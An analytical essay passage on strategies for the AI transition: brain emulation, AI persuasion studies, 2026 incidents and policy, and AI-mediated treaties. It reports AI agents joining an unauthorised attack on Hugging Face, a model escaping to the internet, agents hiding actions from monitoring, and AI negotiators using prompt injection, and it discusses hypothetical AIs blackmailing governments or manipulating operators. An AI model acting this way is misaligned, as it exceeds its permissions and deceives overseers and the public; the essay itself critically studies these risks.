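Small chemical changes alter how people think. Antidepressants affect emotion, some sedatives interfere with memory, and a difference in a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects thinking style. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might be recognisably the same person but learn and feel differently, as if after years on a drug, or could turn out "effectively drunk or insane". Insanity would be easy to notice, but an emulation whose caution or loyalty had shifted a little might pass every test.

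Even a perfect copy would be in a very strange position. At 10,000 times human speed, it would experience one second as nearly three hours and would wait about a week for a colleague who took a minute to answer a question. One forum writer who favours uploading thought that a single fast upload would be very lonely and would also have to cope with being copied, paused and edited. He could name fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading.

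People also change even when the copy has no errors. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* was fairly sure his values had changed over the past ten years, and expected a much faster copy of himself to diverge from him quickly. At Arbital's speed, ten years pass in about nine hours, so the operators could entrust alignment to fifty people they knew and find them a decade older the next morning.

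They could limit the drift by saving each emulation at the start and going back to the saved version every few subjective months, keeping only written notes from the previous round. This might work tolerably well for watchers, who mostly deal with one alarm at a time. Resetting would hurt the researchers much more, because someone who has thought about a problem for thirty years knows things that aren't in their notes. It also raises the question of whether resetting a person amounts to killing them.

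The same forum writer counted uploading himself as a pivotal act partly because he would run a million times faster and could copy and rewrite himself, so he could probably gain enough control of the world to prevent every existential risk. People fear that a misaligned AI would gain control in the same way. In another discussion, someone proposed uploading many people with varied values and enhancing them all slowly, so that none could dominate the others. A critic answered that the uploads would be smarter than their supervisors, would be hard to control if they got enough computing power, and might destroy humanity out of curiosity. The proposer agreed this was a fair point but still thought uploads were significantly more likely to be safe than an AI produced by machine learning, since they would presumably think and act much more like humans.

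The memo disagrees, arguing that people can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing it. It is right about the effort, but people cannot yet predict what a model will do with real power by looking inside it. People have thousands of years of experience judging other people, which would be a good reason to trust an accurate emulation running at ordinary speed for a few years, with colleagues and limited authority. That experience is much weaker evidence about someone who has spent a century in a computer, so running Arbital's researchers fast enough to be useful would also make them harder to trust.

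### What would they do about a dangerous project?

Neither group of emulations can stop anyone just by thinking. If the watchers learn that a company is about to train a dangerous AGI, they could tell its government, break into its computers or send someone to the building. Bensinger writes only that they would "locally intervene", and any forceful intervention would raise the same problems of retaliation and authority as every other forceful act. Speed helps the watchers plan, but it doesn't make events outside happen faster. If an inspector has to fly for ten hours to reach a site, a watcher running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of more than a year.

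Emulations would also be expensive for ordinary monitoring. On the memo's figures, an hour of an emulated person's work costs $8,000 to $40,000, while an hour of a senior professional's costs about $200. A government that wanted a thousand trustworthy analysts could hire them, and existing AI could sort the satellite images. Emulations would be worth the money if the monitoring had to be secret, or if a rival AI moved too fast for ordinary people to respond.

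The emulated researchers in Arbital's proposal are supposed to make intervention unnecessary by solving alignment. Another forum commenter usually imagines a similar plan, in which emulations go on to build a fully aligned AI without physically interfering with anyone. The emulations or their AI would have to stop anyone else who was about to destroy the world, but that need might never arise if the team had a long enough lead. The plan works only if fifty people can solve a problem nobody has solved so far, and then build the AI before their rivals finish.

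### The AI that builds them

AI can also do at least as much as an emulated human. One commenter gave this as the standard objection to the plan, because anyone able to run a human mind on a computer will already have better-than-human AI, which may improve rapidly from there. Arbital's answer is to limit that AI to building scanners and computers, without larger goals. The work could all happen in laboratories, which would avoid most of the difficulty of having an AI search the open world for GPUs.

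The job is less narrow than melting GPUs in another way, because to turn a scan into a working person, the AI must learn how people store memories, form desires and change their minds. It would know at least as much about human psychology as the alignment-solving AI that Yudkowsky considered too dangerous, and that knowledge would equip it well to manipulate its operators. It could also alter the emulations slightly, in ways nobody could detect by comparing them with the people it had scanned. The team might confine the AI to single cells and tissue samples and let ordinary software assemble the brain, but somebody would still have to find out why the first emulated mouse behaved abnormally.

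Partial success could also be dangerous, because the rules by which neurons learn would be useful long before anyone could copy a whole person. A rival who obtained them might build a brain-like AI with nobody's values in it. Of twenty major advances in AI that the memo lists, only two owe much to neuroscience, and both date from 1989 or earlier. That is some reassurance, but those advances drew on what human neuroscientists knew, while this plan has an AGI work out in a few months how the brain learns. A team could keep the results secret, as it would also have to do with the AGI.

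Emulation fits best in a world where something else has already stopped the race to build more powerful AI. Researchers would then have time to scan carefully, test on mice and monkeys, and run the first human emulations slowly. The memo reaches much the same conclusion, but gives only about a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to such a moratorium and emulations also turn out to be useful. The commenter who imagined emulations building an aligned AI no longer recommends that plan. He doesn't think people can solve alignment well enough to use an AI this way, and would prefer international agreements that ban dangerous technology while humanity looks for ways to make itself wiser.

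## Could an aligned AI stop the race by persuasion, demonstration or treaty?

Governments could ban dangerous AI without destroying anything, but the most powerful governments would first have to want a ban. An aligned AI might persuade them with arguments, show them how dangerous other AI systems are, or help them negotiate an agreement they could all accept. These ideas alarm people less than melting chips does, but depend much more on how governments react.

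### What the persuasion experiments measured

In 2025 a team led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews such work, the models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and tailoring messages to the individual added little. Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues found that AI could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts.

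In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reported a harder test, which compared AI systems with people of proven skill at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, spent a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The table shows how much more their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

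| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished about four points behind it.

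Much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI also raised more real money than human canvassers did. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence.

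Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### From a conversation to a ban

The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and lost nothing by changing their minds. If an AI asked a president to close the country's fastest-growing industry, advisers, donors and generals would argue against it, probably with AI of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have such systems, the companies that build them gain influence because they decide which positions the systems promote. The developer of the first AGI would have this advantage only while its rivals' models were much worse.

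A ban also has to last. Suppose the United States and China each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a ban each year. The chance that both still have it after thirteen years is 0.95<sup>26</sup>, or about 26 per cent. A developer could have its AI repeat the conversations every few months to stop opinions drifting back, but that would amount to a permanent campaign aimed at whole populations.

Yudkowsky objects that public argument will not stop the last developer. He estimated that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, six would each be able to. If an AI has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each of them to stop, and their decisions are independent, it has a 53 per cent chance of persuading all six. Persuading a government avoids part of this problem because a government can compel companies that disagree to stop. But one forum commenter found it hard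 to imagine a media campaign in the United States that would shut down state-sponsored research in China, and the Chinese government controls what its citizens read.

How the AI persuades also matters. Honest persuasion gives people reasons they can check and is open about who is arguing and why, while manipulation relies on falsehoods, threats or weaknesses in people's judgement. In the experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. An honest AI would therefore lose little persuasiveness by keeping to the truth, provided there were enough true things to say, but its opponents could lie with little penalty.

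Another commenter imagined an AI that blackmails or fast-talks the major governments into banning AI research and then shuts itself down. Such a ban might collapse once somebody found out how it came about. An AI able to do this to governments could also do it to the people checking whether it was aligned.

### The demonstrations of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gave an unplanned demonstration when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

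The AI companies reacted first. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training over the summer. Later that month, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By then it had fixed flaws that its own agents found when told to try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment, which includes offline environments. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. No law required any of these pauses, and each company decided when to resume.

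On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Coordinating the pace is the proposal closest to a pivotal act, but it bound nobody because it would need other companies to agree.

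On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, it mentions that governments might later write these measures into law. A company could comply fully with the accord and still build an AGI. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

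### Bills, votes and summits

Congress has considered binding rules. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

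Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that Lieu's bill might not have applied to the July attack that preceded it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

Another House bill, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says developers could generally release a model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. Trump's executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out using its voluntary review system as a mandatory licence.

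In the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some were presumably worried about electricity bills rather than extinction. The Democrats won both chambers, but the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senate Democrats intend to start on a comprehensive bill in January.

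The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would compare ways of testing models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

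Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's later statement that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government announced a limit on training, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

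The American government did issue one binding rule that month. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. But the rule was meant to slow a rival's progress, and it came during a scandal over an alleged Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's chief executive.

### Why the warning produced so little

One commenter on Otto Barten's article about regulation, apparently the researcher Carl Shulman, had predicted that the visible growth of AI's power would strengthen both the fear of disaster and the desire to get powerful AI first, and that the fear would have trouble prevailing when the two conflicted. In November Bessent treated evidence that AI can be dangerous as a reason to build it faster than China. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

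Five months is not long, though, and nobody died in the July attack. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it did not require them to close reactors. The American and Chinese warning channel is similar but not binding. A worse AI incident might produce stronger rules, and Congress already has bills before it that it could pass.

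An aligned AI could demonstrate the danger better than an accident would. In one forum discussion, someone imagined a partly aligned AI telling its developers that it couldn't guarantee it would stay aligned if it improved itself, and that building it had been an extremely dangerous gamble. A reply suggested asking such an AI for experiments that show exactly how training goes wrong. False alarms would do limited harm, because a developer who wrongly believes a safe design is dangerous only wastes time. But an AI able to find these failures might itself be dangerous. It might also produce ideas that help people build stronger systems, or describe only the problems that its developers could solve without noticing the AI's own.

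### Would a failed takeover bring a ban?

The first commenter in that discussion also suggested that the world would ban AI if a misaligned system tried to take over and narrowly failed, killing between tens of thousands and millions of people. The commenter called deliberately causing this "an obviously incredibly dumb idea". The reply was that governments might respond by building AGI themselves, each believing it would be more careful than the last developer, and that the chance of a lasting ban was probably below 10 per cent.

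Nobody should seek such an event, even apart from the mass murder it would involve. Suppose a failed attack has a 10 per cent chance of producing a ban. If the attack has more than about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding, it is more likely to end humanity than to cause a ban. Nobody knows how to ensure that a powerful AI's attack narrowly fails. If investigators learned that someone had deliberately allowed the attack, they would have good reason to distrust everyone who had warned about AI.

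A treaty could instead settle in advance how governments must respond to a warning. Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, has proposed such a treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. National AI safety institutes would audit large models during development, and governments would be legally required to pause any model whose risks the institutes judged unacceptable. Governments could sign while they still disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but the treaty would need both the United States and China to join.

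### What an AI could add to a negotiation

Negotiators often settle for worse terms than they could get because neither side will reveal what it cares about most. Suppose two governments are arguing about inspections and limits on data centres. One puts 70 per cent of its weight on inspections and 30 per cent on the limits, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 per cent of what it wants, but each would get 70 per cent if it got its way on the issue it cares about more. An AI that heard both sides in confidence could find the better deal and search far more combinations than human diplomats could.

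The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted statements the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the likely favourite, which it revised after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

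That is a modest improvement over mediators who were ordinary participants, and the groups, unlike governments, had little reason to lie about their opinions. In 2025 Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI negotiators and ran over 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm, friendly agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones claimed a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, planting instructions in a message to take control of the other side's AI. A government would be reckless to tell its bottom line to a mediator that its opponent might be able to control this way.

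Both sides would also have to trust any AI that inspected their work, and China is unlikely to accept one trained in California. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI cooperated with the review, and no rival government was trying to corrupt the AI.

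### An AI that keeps the bargain

An agreement depends most on AI when an AI enforces it. Governments that promise not to race have reason to break the promise once they think they can win. They might instead jointly build an AI system and give it some of their power, so that it carries out the agreement even if one side later regrets it.

A commenter who appears to be Shulman briefly mentions such a treaty while arguing that an aligned AI may make a ban unnecessary. The AI could run factories and security forces, build defences against biological and cyber attack, and use unclaimed resources in space to grow far beyond any later rival. If physics allowed a tiny group to destroy even a civilisation that large, the civilisation would discover this before the group did. It could then negotiate an AI-enforced treaty or, failing that, impose a ban. He also thinks growth this fast could let one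 country disarm the others, so rivals would have to choose between a verifiable deal and a race to expand.

Some arithmetic shows when a deal is possible. Suppose each of two countries believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, and both believe the race has a probability *r* of destroying everyone. Each then expects to get 0.6 × (1 − *r*) of the future by racing and will refuse a smaller share in a treaty. Both can be satisfied only if the two shares add up to no more than the whole:

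1.2 × (1 − *r*) ≤ 1, so *r* ≥ 1/6

If both countries think the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, each demands 54 per cent and they cannot agree. If they think it is 20 per cent, each will accept 48 per cent, so a deal is possible. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make a treaty possible even if it frightened neither country into stopping alone. An AI that gave both countries a more realistic estimate of who would win might also make a treaty possible.

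Barten replied that an aligned AI has to answer to people, who would find a growing power in space terrifying and would want to restrain it. Existential Risk Observatory adds that the first aligned AI may be strong enough to help with defence but too weak, or not authorised, to block every rival. If attack is then easier than defence, one misaligned AI would be enough to kill everyone. An enforcement AI would face the same problem, and each country would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in it.

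### The gain-of-function challenge

When Critch proposed that many institutions should together build the means to shut down rogue AI, Yudkowsky told him to start with something easier: "Go get gain-of-function banned, even, that should be vastly simpler." Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other pathogens, which can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Few companies make money from it, and no country expects to dominate the world with it. Yudkowsky thinks that if governments cannot ban this research, they will not ban AGI.

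Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were only an observer, but that it was unproductive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. This concedes that the odds may be poor, but it is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what to work on, since an unlikely treaty may be better than a pivotal act that is even less likely to succeed.

Events since then mostly support Yudkowsky. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and some intelligence agencies suspect that it came from a laboratory. In May 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it at home until new rules were ready. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and restricts only one government's funding, so it falls far short of a worldwide ban. The comparison with AI is imperfect,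 because few voters choose a candidate over virology, while many did so over AI in 2026. Governments have also banned dangerous work before. Most have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

### Which route needs superhuman AI?

Existing models can out-argue experts in a text conversation. Nobody knows whether a superhuman model could change a government's policy for decades, and if it could, its developers would have trouble telling its honest arguments from manipulation. Demonstrating danger requires only a dangerous system, and OpenAI's agents were capable enough for that in July. People have drafted treaties, and today's models could help negotiate one.

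Only the AI-enforced treaty seems to need a much more powerful AI, because the enforcer has to withstand the governments it restrains. But two states could begin with human inspectors and a system that only detects violations. A developer that waited for AGI before trying to broker a treaty would have to negotiate with governments that had a strong new reason to seize the AGI.
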